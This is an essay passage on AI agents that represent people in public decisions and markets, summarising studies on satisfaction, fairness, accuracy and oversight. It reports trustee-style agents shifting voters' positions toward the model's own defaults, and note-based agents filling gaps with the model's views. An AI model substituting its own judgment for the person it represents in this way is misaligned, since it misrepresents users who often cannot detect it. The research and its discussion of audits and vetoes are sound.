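Someone who knows all this could tell her agent to be long-winded and stubborn, while a less experienced neighbor asks hers to be polite and brief. Evidence from bargaining suggests that stubbornness doesn't always help. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, and instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warmth was crucial to success in a large competition between negotiating agents. Stubborn agents may do better in policy discussions than in markets, possibly because a buyer can walk away from an unpleasant seller, whereas the Policy Writer has to take everyone's messages into account.

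Organizers could remove much of this advantage by setting the same message length for every agent, rotating the speaking order, giving everyone the same model and asking each person for percentages. Anthis and colleagues also suggest speaking budgets, which would limit how often an agent speaks but let it choose when. Nobody has tested how these budgets affect representation.

Other inequalities would be harder to remove. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) considers differences in how many agents people have, as well as in access and quality, so organizers would need to limit how many agents each person sends. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that people with weaker agents do worse in negotiations. The remedies it describes include a basic service for everyone and a system of credentials that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability.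 Credentials suit a market better than a public decision, which has to include everyone it affects.

People have unequal influence in human meetings too. A mother who defers to her son in person might give an agent instructions she wouldn't say in front of him. The agent could then reduce the inequality between them, provided he doesn't help her write the instructions.

### What 746 people thought

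Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, meaning that they published their hypotheses in advance. They recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and analyzed the responses of 746. Each person tried three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

- In direct discussion, the person joined four AI agents playing other members of the public.
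- With a pluralistic agent, the person gave an interview and the agent took their place in the discussion.
- With a single AI, the person gave an interview and one model wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four simulated ones.

Most people preferred to take part themselves. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment on delegating decisions in a game, after which most participants also said they would rather play themselves.

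The study's main claim is that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. Each percentage is

share recovered = (agent − single AI) / (direct − single AI),

where the differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. On a satisfaction questionnaire, the agent scored 0.26 above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it, and 0.26/0.38 is 68%. The study measured satisfaction in two other ways, and the same calculation gives lower figures for both.

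| Measure | Agent above single AI | Direct above single AI | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

(The fairness figure comes from unrounded numbers.) The percentages also depend on how little people liked the single AI. If they had liked it 0.2 standard deviations less, the 68% figure would have been 79%, even with no change in how much they liked the agents.

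Direct discussion was also a poor substitute for a citizens' assembly, because the other participants were all chatbots. One person complained that the chatbots were hard to keep up with. People were evenly split when Anthis and colleagues asked them to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried in the study.

People generally said that their agents represented them accurately and didn't say things they wouldn't have said. There were exceptions, including one person who felt their agent "was steamrolled". People were less satisfied with agents than with direct discussion, but differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of this gap. Part of what they missed may therefore have been taking part themselves, which a more accurate agent would not give them.

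Ratings can't show whether an agent got its person a good result. The fairness questionnaire, for example, asked whether the process was free of bias, but a participant who saw one discussion had little way of knowing. In part of its market experiment, Anthropic secretly assigned some employees a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45, when the median price was $12. But people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for the stronger and 4.06 for the weaker on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair. If people can't tell when their agent gets them a worse price, they are unlikely to notice when it loses them a few points of a public budget.

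Participants were also present while their agents spoke, rating the discussions as they went along. This may help explain why they changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 points after being represented, nearly as much as the 15.4 points after direct discussion. Some of that change may come from answering the same question twice. In practice, most people would use an agent to avoid having to watch, so they might learn very little from the discussion.

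### Representatives with and without a person behind them

In an earlier paper, *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose a different standard for a good representative. The group decision reached with the agent should be worth as much to the participants, on average, as the one they would have reached with the person there. By this standard, the agent doesn't have to say exactly what the person would say.

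Jarrett and colleagues tested their agents with data from British participants who had used the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator described in the last section. They trained models to take a person's original opinion and write that person's critique of a draft group statement. When the trained models' critiques replaced those of one member or the whole group, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Critiques from models without this training lowered it significantly. Another model made these predictions, and Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the firmest test. They intend their agents for simulations, not as substitutes for people in real decisions.

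By their standard, an agent represents someone perfectly if it leaves the outcome unchanged. Even a useless agent would meet that standard if the mediator ignored the person completely, and they observed that the mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed sharply from the rest. In one of their examples, a participant warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model replied that it agreed with the draft, which "captures the nuances of the issue well", while the larger one raised the concern.

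In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) explored a more ambitious use, a personal agent that could vote on each policy separately for its user. Voters normally have to accept a candidate's whole program. The researchers used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made during Brazil's 2022 presidential election between pairs of policies from the programs of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They trained six models on half of the volunteers and predicted the choices of the rest from characteristics such as politics, age and education.

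The best model predicted people's policy choices correctly 77% of the time. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models were more accurate than assuming that people always favor policies from their own side's candidate. But this test is closer to simulating a population than to delegation, because the people had given the models no instructions. In a separate test, estimates of the whole group's preferences improved more when a model filled in missing choices for people who had already made some, which supports asking people first.

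The models were also more accurate for liberals and for people with a college education, which could change the result of a vote. Suppose 55 of 100 people support a rule, and the agents voting for all 100 are right 77% of the time. If the agents misjudge supporters and opponents at the same rate, the rule gets about 53 votes and passes. If they misjudge 30% of supporters and 15% of opponents, they are still right about 77% of the time, but the rule gets about 45 votes and fails.

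In some systems, the agents aren't based on real individuals. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a tool in which a model reads a policy proposal, invents stakeholders whom it might affect, and has agents argue for them. Users can also choose the stakeholders themselves. The tool reports remaining disagreements instead of forcing a consensus, which could help an official spot objections early. But if the model omits an affected group, such as nursing home residents, no one from that group is involved who could point out the omission. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues caution against treating the results as a consultation with the population.

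### What an agent does when its instructions run out

A short interview can't cover everything. The woman may have told her agent that she wants to make her own medical decisions, but the discussion could turn to whether relatives may see her records. The agent can then stay silent or guess, and its guess may reflect the underlying model more than her views.

When an agent's notes about its user are incomplete, the model's views may fill the gaps. *Habermolt* offers suggestive evidence of this from a public website where agents deliberate for their users. An agent keeps notes about its user and can join a discussion using only those notes or interview the user about the topic first. On a measure of textual similarity where identical opinions score 1, opinions written from notes alone averaged 0.745 with others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview.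 In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the users who gave them may have differed from the rest.

The risk grows if an agent is supposed to judge what is good for someone instead of following their stated views. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared these two roles using invented profiles of American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much each outcome would benefit the voter in the short and long term, and chose the option with the higher weighted total.

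On contested issues, GPT-4o's votes matched its default position 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83% of the time when it acted as a trustee that gave most weight to the long term. Across the four models tested, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shifts toward the models' default positions were largest for Republican and low-income voters.

The trustees also moved closer to expert opinion on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, which Fulay and colleagues count as a possible benefit. But every model's default answers already matched expert opinion on those subjects, so the trustees may have moved toward the model's defaults on each issue, whether or not those matched expert opinion. An agent that may change position when someone refutes the reasons of the person it represents has a little of the trustee's freedom, because the model decides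 what counts as a refutation.

### Checking what an agent said

The website described in *Habermolt* lets users edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and it then recalculates the group's statement. Each week, another model looks for the agent's action most likely to misrepresent the user, and the site emails that action to the user for review. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents the site hosted had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have checked. Correcting an agent's notes affects only future discussions, so users must find and fix older mistakes one by one.

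In Anthropic's market, agents closed deals without any prior review, though the company says people shouldn't deploy agents this way in the real world. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. That mistake was easy for him to notice, but a patient might never find out that her agent had misstated her views on life support.

A veto would offer stronger protection. The hospitals could agree that no rule takes effect until a majority of the people represented have read and approved it. This would restore much of the consent that people give up when they delegate, but reviewing the rules would take up some of the time they save.

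A random audit would cost less. The hospitals could pay 100 randomly chosen patients to read what their agents had said and report any errors. If agents had misrepresented 10% of all patients, the audit's estimate would usually fall between 4% and 16%. That is precise enough to detect a serious general problem, but the hospitals would need to audit small groups, such as elderly Korean Americans, separately.
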